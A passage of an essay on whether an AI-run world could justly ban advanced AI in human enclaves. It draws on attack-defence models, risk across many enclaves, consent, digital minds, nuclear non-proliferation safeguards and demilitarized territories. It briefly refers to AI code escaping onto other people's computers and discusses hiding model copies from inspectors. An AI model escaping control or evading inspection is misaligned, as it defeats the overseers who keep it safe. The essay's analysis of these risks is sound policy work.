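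In their example of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points and needs more than twice the defender's strength at that point to break through. The defender does best by spreading its forces evenly, with a tenth at each point. An attacker who sends everything to one point therefore needs more than a fifth of the defender's total force, so an enclave with a thousandth of the outsiders' forces could not break through.

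The model of cyberattacks concerns software flaws that an attacker finds before the defender does. If a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random, an attacker who spends A units against a defender who spends D can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D) / N

This holds as long as neither side spends more than N. Suppose the AI-run world's software has 1,000 flaws, the outsiders spend 900 units looking for them, and the enclave spends 10. The enclave can expect to find 10 × 100 / 1,000 = 1 usable flaw, even though the outsiders have outspent it ninety to one. If both sides spend half as much, the ratio is the same, but the enclave can expect to find nearly three. If the outsiders spend 1,000 units, the enclave can expect to find none.

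A large lead in resources fully protects the outsiders only if it lets them find every flaw in their software. An AI-run world seems more likely to manage this than any defender today. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence would win decisively if automated tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which would probably happen if the enclave had copied the outsiders' tools. So for software, the objection may well succeed in the long run, though there could be a dangerous period first.

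Missiles are different. The expected number of hits in a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the missile defence literature is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. If P is one half and Q is 1, a defender with 100 interceptors can expect about 0.01 hits from an attack of 10 missiles. A defender with 10,000 interceptors facing 1,000 missiles has the same ratio but can expect about one hit. The outsiders' lead would therefore protect them well against one small arsenal but less well as arsenals grew. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

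Garfinkel and Dafoe's general explanation of why defence eventually wins assumes that a defender who fully protects a point can hold it. A new disease might break that assumption. Every human body is a possible point of attack, and nobody can protect it fully until there is a vaccine or a treatment. A single infection can also spread to other people. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, so their models do not show whether defence would win against a new disease. Much would depend on how quickly the AI-run world could recognize the disease and make enough medicine.

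The enclave's shortage of hardware might not limit the damage much either, because a system that escaped could use other people's computers, as the code in Anthropic's incident did on a small scale. Humans elsewhere could be in danger even if the AI systems governing them were not. A pandemic, for example, might kill most of those humans and leave the AI systems unharmed. Other enclaves would probably be the least protected.

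Later work makes the balance of attack and defence harder to apply. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. If this carried over to enclaves, an AI-run world with good but incomplete defences might fare worst. But a model of two states deciding how much to arm is a rather poor fit for an AI-run world and a small enclave, and the finding that easy attack makes wars shorter and less destructive would not hold for a pandemic.

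An enclave might try to reassure outsiders by building AI only for defence. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) asks whether there is a meaningful balance of attack and defence at all, and describes a dispute in international relations over whether states can judge one another's intentions from the forces they choose. Defensive realists think they may be able to, while offensive realists consider such signals hopeless because of the incentives aggressors face. AI makes the signal weaker still, because a system that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit.

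The AI-run world could probably stop most of what a small enclave might attempt. The premise looks sound only for harms that arrive before outsiders have a defence and that either spread by themselves or need to succeed only once.

### Why the number of enclaves matters

A risk that is tolerable from one enclave may be intolerable if a thousand enclaves each pose it. Nobody knows how large the risk is, but suppose each enclave with advanced AI has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. With n enclaves over t years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^(n × t).

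| Enclaves with advanced AI | In one year | In ten years | In a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the combined risk from 1,000 enclaves below 1 percent a century, the yearly risk from each would have to be about 1 in 10 million. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show that a laboratory was that safe.

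Bostrom uses similar reasoning about individuals. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. At a rate of one in a million, an enclave of 300,000 people would probably have no such person, but a thousand enclaves of that size would have about 300. Screening laboratory staff could help while a dangerous technology still needed special skills and equipment. Once anyone could use it, removing half of the dangerous people would reduce the risk by much less than half, because a few people would be enough to cause mass destruction.

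The enclaves' risks might not be independent. If they all ran copies of the same model, they would share its faults. Catastrophes would then cluster, so the chance of at least one would be lower than in the table, but several enclaves might fail together.

An enclave could also point out that outsiders run AI projects too. If there were 100,000 of these, each as dangerous as an enclave's, 1,000 enclaves would increase the number of dangerous projects by only 1 percent. The outsiders would have to show that enclave projects were considerably more dangerous than theirs. They might be able to, since they can monitor their own laboratories but have promised not to monitor the enclaves. But they would need evidence about both kinds of project, which the table alone does not provide.

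### Whether outsiders can appeal to consent

Bostrom and colleagues describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She shares the risk when someone builds superintelligence, but has no say in whether they build it. People in the AI-run world could object to an enclave developing advanced AI on the same grounds.

The dissenters, however, were once in the girl's position. They opposed the handover, but others went ahead and exposed them to whatever dangers it carried. They might reasonably ask why consent matters only now.

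This reply has some force, but less than it seems to. Many outsiders had no part in the handover, and some were born after it. Even those who supported it still have a claim to safety, just as a reckless driver can object when another reckless driver heads straight for him.

A more serious difficulty is that lack of consent may not justify a ban. Bostrom and colleagues derive a "Risk Compensation Principle" from the girl's case, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them. The principle gives those people a claim to payment or a share of the benefits, but not a veto. Bostrom and colleagues also warn against applying it so strictly that it discourages useful experiments. If everyone at risk had a veto, the handover could not have happened, and the AI-run world could not run its own advanced systems today.

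An enclave would find it hard to compensate outsiders for the risk from its AI. It could not pay people whom a catastrophe had killed, so it would have to pay in advance, and it would probably have little that a much richer society wanted. The AI-run world could easily afford to compensate the enclave. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. The outsiders might therefore owe the enclave a good deal for the risks of the handover, and more if they also made it give up AI.

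The enclave's own consent is also complicated. Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If such systems existed, they argue, a person's agreement would no longer be enough to make most deals acceptable. One remedy they suggest is to count consent as valid only if the human party had access to a qualified AI adviser. Under that rule, an enclave signing away its right to AI would need a very good AI to read the treaty, and one supplied by the other side would be a poor choice.

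The appeal to consent does support a common limit on risk. If outsiders limit the risk the enclave may impose on them, they should accept the same limit on the risk their own AI imposes on the enclave.

### Protecting the residents from their own AI

Outsiders might instead defend the ban as a way to protect people inside the enclave, who would be closest to any accident. For adults who understand and accept the danger, this is paternalism, and it fits badly with a promise to leave them alone. The ban could also do them more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon lead to medicine that overcomes ageing. If outsiders banned AI in the enclave and did not supply this medicine, some residents would die from ageing that it could have prevented.

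The case is stronger for residents who have not accepted the risk, including children and anyone who voted against the project. Advanced AI could also change the enclave's politics. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without support from the public or wider elites, and take a larger share of what the country produces. The leaders of a small enclave might need very few such systems to become impossible to remove.

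If an enclave gave AI systems the vote, they could also outvote the humans by copying themselves, and in a small electorate this would not take many copies. The enclave could refuse such voters or limit copying without a ban from outside.

Outsiders could address much of the worry about children and dissenters by guaranteeing that anyone may leave, as the common government does in Alexander's archipelago. That guarantee would help less against an accident that killed everyone before they could leave, or against a regime that used AI to guard the border. The risk to residents is therefore some reason to restrict an enclave's AI, at least where residents cannot leave, but a much weaker one than the risk to outsiders.

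### Protecting digital minds made in the enclave

An enclave's computers might also contain minds that could suffer. Restricting the enclave's AI to protect them would not be paternalistic, because the possible victims are not the people who chose to build it. This reason would apply even if the AI posed no danger to the outside world.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. Some digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* says these could be "super-beneficiaries", far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds could also outnumber humans by far, since people could create them much faster. *Digital Minds* says that if conscious systems turned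 out to be useful and easy to copy, a population explosion could follow.

Bostrom and colleagues call the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime" and explain why people might commit it without noticing. A mind that runs inside a processor has no face and may be unable to cry out. Developers routinely create and discard large numbers of agents during training, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be before it can suffer. It may also be unclear what counts as mistreating a mind unlike any animal's. A small community with modest hardware could therefore do a great deal of this harm in private.

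It is very uncertain whether any of these minds would be conscious. *Digital Minds* raises the possibility that designs that produce consciousness will have little commercial value, in which case few people would build them. Even if an enclave did build them, a ban on advanced AI would be a poor way to protect its digital minds, because Bostrom and colleagues expect that mind crime could begin well before AI reaches human level. A rule meant to prevent mind crime would have to depend on how a system was built and treated, so it might forbid some weak systems and allow some powerful ones.

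The ban would also prevent good lives. If digital minds can gain so much from so few resources, an enclave that treated them well might create a great deal of happiness, and anyone who thinks new happy lives make the world better would count the ban as a loss. The AI-run world would also have far more digital minds than any enclave. Its claim to protect digital minds would be more convincing if it held itself to the same standards and let someone other than its own AI systems judge whether it met them.

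This seems to support rules on how anyone may treat digital minds, and some right of inspection. It would support a ban only if outsiders had good reason to expect serious mistreatment and no way to detect it.

### What follows if only some of the premises hold

If outsiders could contain any harm an enclave's AI caused, they would have a reason to strengthen their defences and make the enclave pay for damage, but not a good reason to ban the AI. More likely, they could contain most harms but not all. The argument then supports a ban on work that leads to the few harms they could not stop, such as engineered pandemics. This narrow ban might be hard to separate from a full ban, because a sufficiently capable general system could do the forbidden work whenever someone asked it to.

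If an enclave's AI endangered outsiders, but the AI-run world exposed the enclave to just as much danger, outsiders could not fairly restrict the enclave alone. They would have to reduce the risk they impose or tolerate the enclave's. If a milder measure such as outside supervision worked, a ban would be unnecessary however great the danger was.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it can be doubtful even if each one is fairly plausible. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent. That might still be enough to justify some restriction when billions of lives are at stake, but a permanent ban would certainly burden people who had never harmed anyone.

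If outsiders wait for better evidence, they might act too late. Bostrom warns that the time between discovering a danger and needing a defence against it could be as short as hours or days, too short to build a system of control from nothing. He suggests that governments could build the capacity for intrusive monitoring in advance and not fully use it at first. He concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely, and the people of an enclave would have particular reason to fear it.

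The answer could also depend on the number of enclaves, since one might be safe enough to permit when a thousand would not be. The first enclave to ask would then have a better claim than the last, and it is hard to see how outsiders could justify that to the last.

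## What nuclear non-proliferation shows about giving up a technology

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is probably the best precedent for an agreement under which an enclave would give up advanced AI. Governments settled for it after a 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy failed. Under the treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while a few keep theirs. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

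### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. A country that built its first bomb later can join only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

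Under Article II, all the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to accept help in making them. Under Article III, they also accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Exporters may sell nuclear material and specialized equipment to these countries only if safeguards will cover the material.

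In return, Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members with the technology promise to share it. Article V offers the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. The nuclear powers were to charge as little as possible for the devices, and nothing for the research behind them. Little came of this, but the arrangement resembles letting an enclave use advanced AI that outsiders host, since the receiving country would get the benefit without owning the device.

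The nuclear powers made a larger promise in Article VI, which commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline.

Any member may withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It has to explain these events and give three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

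The original treaty was also a trial, and after 25 years its members were to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed time. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Changing its terms is much harder, because an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear powers as well as a majority of the members.

### How inspectors keep track of the material

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives this equation for one site over one period:

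material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If a stocktake finds only 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed items, the unaccounted-for amount should be zero, and inspectors investigate any discrepancy. A plant that handles powders or liquids will normally have some discrepancy, because no measurement is exact.

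The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). The amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

At a big plant, measurement errors can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent when a reprocessing plant accounts for its plutonium. If a plant separated 8,000 kg a year, about what Japan planned for its plant at Rokkasho, a single annual balance would have a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities (each roughly enough for one bomb). Inspectors could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from the accounts alone, so they also seal containers, install cameras, take samples and check stocks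 between the annual balances.

They also need to find out in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would take to turn different materials into finished metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
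| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates are cautious because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time for transport and final assembly. The shorter the estimated time, the more often inspectors should visit.

Bookkeeping works only for material that inspectors know about. In 1991, they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It gives inspectors more information and wider access, so they can check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. If they find no sign of hidden material or activity, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol,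 it can usually draw that conclusion only about declared material.

The IAEA's rules for countries with very little nuclear material may be the most relevant to a small enclave. From 1974, such countries could sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspended most safeguards procedures, including inspections. In 2005, the IAEA's governing board judged this a weakness. The revised protocol still spares these countries much of the paperwork, but it requires a first inventory and access for inspectors, and a country loses the exemption once it decides to build a nuclear facility. An enclave with a few servers could have similar terms.

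The inspection system is fairly small for what it does. In 2025, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 sites, about ten days per site on average, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The IAEA drew conclusions about 179 states.

### Japan and Iran: close to a bomb without having one

A country can follow every rule and still acquire most of what it needs for a bomb. This latent capability comes from the right to use nuclear technology peacefully, because the same plants and skills can serve both purposes. The country's neighbours care most about its breakout time, which is how long it would take to finish a weapon if it changed its mind.

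Japan is the usual example. It has between 8 and 9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and much more in Britain and France. Eight tonnes is 1,000 significant quantities. If Japan had secretly prepared all the other parts of a bomb, the table suggests that it could make the plutonium parts within weeks. There is no sign that it has, so a working weapon would probably take much longer. China has complained about the stock, but most governments accept it because Japan admits inspectors, relies on an American promise of protection, and has a public that has strongly opposed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These reasons would be hard to write into a treaty, and they don't make the plutonium less usable.

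Iran had far less material, and other governments trusted it far less. Their dispute is about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, which is suitable for reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 113 of the other 139 atoms. Removing another 25 or so brings the uranium to 60 percent, and removing about half an atom more, on average, brings it to the 90 percent typical of weapons. This calculation ignores losses, but it shows why reactor fuel is already much of the way to weapons material and why uranium at 60 percent is nearly there.

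In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limits beyond those in the NPT, including enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keeping no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The 300 kg was measured as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, and contained only about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Iran would have had to enrich a lot of fresh material to make one bomb. The deal also cut the number of centrifuges, and the American government estimated that it lengthened the breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Making a finished bomb would have taken longer.

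The United States left the deal and restored its sanctions in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. By June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits the IAEA estimate of up to ten weapons reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

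That month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The UN's earlier sanctions returned in September. A second war began in February 2026, again with American and Israeli strikes, and the heaviest fighting died down in April.

Before the first strikes, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026, they could not say where the 440.9 kg and another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium were. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that they also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the strikes. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack, and it has accused the United States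 and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes.

The dispute was still unresolved in early December. American ships were blockading Iranian ports, and CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quotes President Trump saying new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Iran remains in the NPT, but its parliament has drafted bills to leave and is ready to pass one if the leadership decides to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

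Supporters of the strikes can point to the IAEA's monitoring, which has found no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi, in Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The strikes may well have delayed an Iranian bomb. But Grossi adds that nothing replaces access, and outsiders now know much less about the material that worries them most. The strikes are not the only reason for this loss of knowledge, since some of the IAEA's questions had gone unanswered for years.

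Military enforcement against an enclave could have the same result. Outsiders could bomb a known data centre, but they might then lose the inspectors who could have told them whether anyone had copied its models.

### How much the treaty achieved

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with them. Today there are nine: the five recognized powers, India, Pakistan, Israel (which does not officially admit having them) and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

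This is a good record, but Kennedy's figures are a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He used them as a warning to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, and they described a future in which the test-ban talks failed. Within months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to ban all but underground tests.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the record is due to the NPT. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation. Sceptics answer that most members never wanted a bomb and many of those that did had other reasons to stop. Bombs are expensive, some countries had a nuclear ally to protect them, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

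Simply comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members cannot show whether the treaty restrains states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all have nuclear weapons, but they probably stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building them. Argentina and Brazil had already accepted inspection of all their nuclear material before they joined, so membership can hardly have been what first restrained them.

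The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped a little. It gave undecided governments a way to check on their neighbours and made secret programmes riskier. But a ban looks most successful when the people under it have little wish to break it. If an enclave's founders disliked AI, decades of compliance would be weak evidence of what would happen once their grandchildren wanted it.

### The complaint about an unequal order

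The oldest objection to the NPT is that it makes a temporary advantage permanent. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons because they tested them early, while the rest may not have any and must let inspectors check. The five allow some inspection under voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA, partly to answer the complaint that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. But they choose which civilian sites to offer, and they can withdraw material. In 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that the selected material had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

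Defenders reply that the countries without bombs gain too. A country is usually safer when inspectors can confirm that its neighbours have no nuclear weapons, and it avoids the cost of an arms race. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to keep track of each other's nuclear material. These benefits do not depend on whether the five disarm.

This defence is fairly convincing about the danger from neighbours, but it doesn't address the danger from the nuclear powers themselves. Similarly, each enclave would be safer from the others if they had no advanced AI, but no safer from the AI-run world.

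The inequality is easier to accept if it is supposed to end, which is why Article VI still causes so much argument. Members review the treaty every five years, and in May 2026 their conference failed to agree on a final document. Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

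The text was already much weaker by then. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. The cuts included criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned afterwards that the five were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own.

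Even so, the members' legal obligations did not change, and no country left the treaty over the result. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still strongly support the treaty in words but have been weak in carrying it out. The record suggests that countries will tolerate an unequal arrangement for a long time if it benefits them in other ways, and that countries with a privilege will defend it together even when they agree on little else.

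### Where an enclave's AI is different

Nuclear bookkeeping works because taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves the store 8 kg short. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the accounts would show nothing missing. The theft also matters more, because 8 kg of plutonium makes about one bomb, while a stolen model can be copied any number of times.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium because inspectors can count them. But the IAEA can keep its plutonium threshold at 8 kg, whereas a limit on chips would have to keep falling. And if an enclave obtained a finished model, its breakout time would be the time needed to load the file onto chips it was allowed to own. That might be less than a day, while the shortest time in the IAEA's table is a week.

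The nuclear bargain also relies on a fairly clear line between weapons and peaceful uses. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, so a country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. The line is much less clear for enrichment plants, which have been the subject of the worst disputes. Advanced AI is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor. The same system could design both a medicine and a pathogen, so an enclave could hardly have an unrestricted right to peaceful use.

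Iran's reactor at Bushehr suggests a partial answer. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent, so Iran does not need an enrichment plant to run it. Bushehr is also the only Iranian site where inspectors have worked since June 2025. An enclave that used AI hosted by outsiders would similarly get a service it wanted without having a dangerous facility to inspect, but it would depend on a supplier that could cut off access.

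The parties would also be very different. The NPT deals with sovereign states, which can refuse to join, form alliances, vote at conferences and leave. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 23 countries voted in favour, three voted against and eight abstained. Iran called the decision unlawful, but its accusers at least had to persuade other governments.

An enclave might have only one powerful neighbour, which could write the treaty, employ the inspectors and judge the results. If the enclave held its land on condition that it kept the ban, a right to withdraw from the treaty would be worth little. The neighbour might not offer that right, since three months' notice would be ample time to hide copies of a model. The enclave's signature would therefore be weaker evidence of consent than a state's, even if its people voted for the treaty.

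Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, is the hardest part to copy. Those governments can make that promise because they could carry on without nuclear weapons. An AI-run world could not promise to work towards giving up AI without promising to end its own form of government, and nobody in the enclave would believe it. It would have to defend a permanent inequality in which it kept advanced AI and the enclave went without. That might be more honest than a promise it kept postponing, but the enclave could not then argue, as non-nuclear states have for half a century, that the other side has broken its word.

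### What an enclave treaty could borrow

The 2015 deal with Iran suggests setting limits well short of the dangerous point. A year of warning after a violation gives governments time to complain, inspect and negotiate before anyone considers force. For AI, such a margin would have to come mainly from keeping finished models out of the enclave.

Inspectors should also work for a body that neither side controls and should not pass on information that would help outsiders plan an attack. Iran's complaint may be self-serving, but any community would hesitate to show its laboratories to people who might be choosing targets. Several enclaves could run the inspections together, as Argentina and Brazil do, if they had the expertise.

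Outsiders could make inspection less one-sided by opening some of their own data centres to the enclave's inspectors. The nuclear powers' voluntary offers to accept inspection are a weak model, because those countries can withdraw what they have offered. A better version would let the enclave's inspectors choose the sites and would cover the AI systems most able to harm the enclave. The enclave would still be weaker, but it would have some evidence about the risks its neighbours impose on it. Ukraine and Libya later found that countries that disarm have good reason to want more than promises.

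The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term may be the most useful thing to copy. It let countries give up nuclear weapons without binding later generations, and it meant the nuclear powers would eventually need a majority of members to renew the treaty. The members gave up that leverage in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely, and the countries without nuclear weapons have had less to bargain with since. Outsiders who relied on a ban for their own safety would resist a fixed term, and they might agree only if the limits stayed in force while the two sides negotiated new ones. Even so, an enclave's negotiators would probably do better to ask for regular renewal than for a promise that the AI-run world will one day give up its AI.

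## What happened to self-governing communities that gave up arms

An enclave would probably lack the sovereignty of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, so its position would be closer to that of a self-governing territory or a small protected country. Several such communities have gone without armed forces or left their defence to someone else. Their histories show whether people who cannot defend themselves go on governing themselves, but they are better evidence about an arms ban than about an AI ban, because none of these communities gave up anything as widely useful as AI. The test is whether residents kept choosing their own government and whether that government kept the powers others had promised it.

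### Åland: a rule that also keeps the owner's troops out

Åland is a Swedish-speaking archipelago of about 30,000 people between Finland and Sweden. It belonged to Russia in 1856, when Britain and France, which had just won the Crimean War, made Russia promise not to fortify it. Hannikainen (1994), in *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status*, describes this as a limit the victors imposed on Russia. The islanders had no say in it and no self-government at the time.

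When Finland became independent in 1917, the Åland islanders asked to rejoin Sweden. Finland refused and offered them autonomy instead. They rejected the offer, and the dispute went to the League of Nations. In 1921, the League gave the islands to Finland but obliged it to guarantee their language, customs and self-government, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *The special status of the Åland Islands*. So the islanders received autonomy as compensation for not being allowed to rejoin Sweden.

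The same year, ten states signed a convention that renewed the demilitarization of Åland and also neutralized it. Demilitarization bans garrisons and fortifications in peacetime, while neutralization bans fighting there during war. The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* (2026) describes the convention's precise terms. Finland may temporarily keep light warships there, up to a total of 6,000 tons, and its military aircraft may fly over the islands but not land. Finland may also fight back against a sudden attack. Soviet Russia did not sign, but in 1940 it made a separate agreement with Finland that gave it a consulate on the islands to check compliance. The convention has no withdrawal clause.

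The military rules have lapsed in wartime. Russia fortified the islands during the First World War, when Britain and France were its allies and had little reason to object. Finland sent troops there during its war with the Soviet Union in 1939–40, and no party to the 1921 convention protested, according to *Demilitarisation of Åland*. A later settlement restored the rules both times.

Åland's self-government has been steadier. Its 30-member parliament makes the law on education, health care, policing and the environment, while Finland keeps foreign affairs, customs and most civil and criminal law. The League was supposed to hear complaints about the autonomy guarantees, but it dissolved in 1946. Åland now relies mostly on Finnish law, which bars Finland from amending the Autonomy Act without the consent of Åland's parliament.

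Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so Åland now lies between two allies that both regard Russia as a threat. The Finnish government maintains that membership changes nothing and that it can defend Åland by itself. But the analyst Henri Vanhanen, quoted in Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija muutti mielensä Ahvenanmaasta*, worries that an attacker might seize a harbour in an operation too small to count as war. He adds that if Åland were not already demilitarized, hardly anyone would propose it today. In a 2025 thesis summarized by The Northern Voices, a Finnish major suggests ending the older conventions by agreement among the signatories and then cancelling the 1940 agreement unilaterally.

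Vanhanen is probably right that nobody would propose demilitarizing Åland now, but ending the status would still not be easy. Finland's foreign ministry reviewed the law in 2023 and found no legally certain way to close even the Russian consulate. An American professor interviewed in Nya Åland's *Professor* (2026) argues that fortifying the islands would do Finland considerable diplomatic harm and improve its defence only slightly. In a poll of March 2026, 73 percent of Ålanders wanted to stay demilitarized. But two in three would take up arms to defend the islands, and residents own 16,000 registered guns, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Ahvenanmaalla riittää aseita ja puolustustahtoa, mutta yksi asia puuttuu*.

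The latest pressure is on Åland's autonomy rather than its demilitarization. Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Finnish government proposed letting the state expropriate property on Åland for national security reasons. The defence ministry would authorize each expropriation, but the islanders can still refuse, because Åland's government would have to agree to each one and Åland's parliament has to approve the change in the law.

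### Palau: eight votes on the same treaty

Palau, a Pacific country of about 17,000 people, gave up control of its defence. The United States had administered it for the United Nations since the 1940s. Under the constitution Palauans wrote, nobody may use, test, store or dispose of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, nuclear power plants or nuclear waste in Palau unless three-quarters of the voters approve in a referendum on that question (Constitute Project, *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*).

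The *Compact of Free Association* (U.S. Department of the Interior, 1986), the treaty that was to end American administration, conflicted with this rule. It gives the United States full authority over Palau's defence and closes the country to every other military. The United States promises not to store or use nuclear weapons in Palau, but it may send in ships and aircraft capable of carrying them, without saying whether any are on board. In exchange, Palau received aid, an American promise to act if anyone attacked it, and the right of its citizens to live and work in the United States.

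A majority of Palauans approved the compact in 1983 and again in 1984, but both votes fell short of the required three-quarters. In February 1986, 72.19 percent approved it. Palau's highest court ruled that this was still not enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules*. The court also found that three sections of the compact conflicted with the nuclear rules, including the one on American authority over defence, according to a letter from one of the plaintiffs' lawyers in United Nations records (1986). The U.S. Congress acknowledged the ruling in its legislation on the compact.

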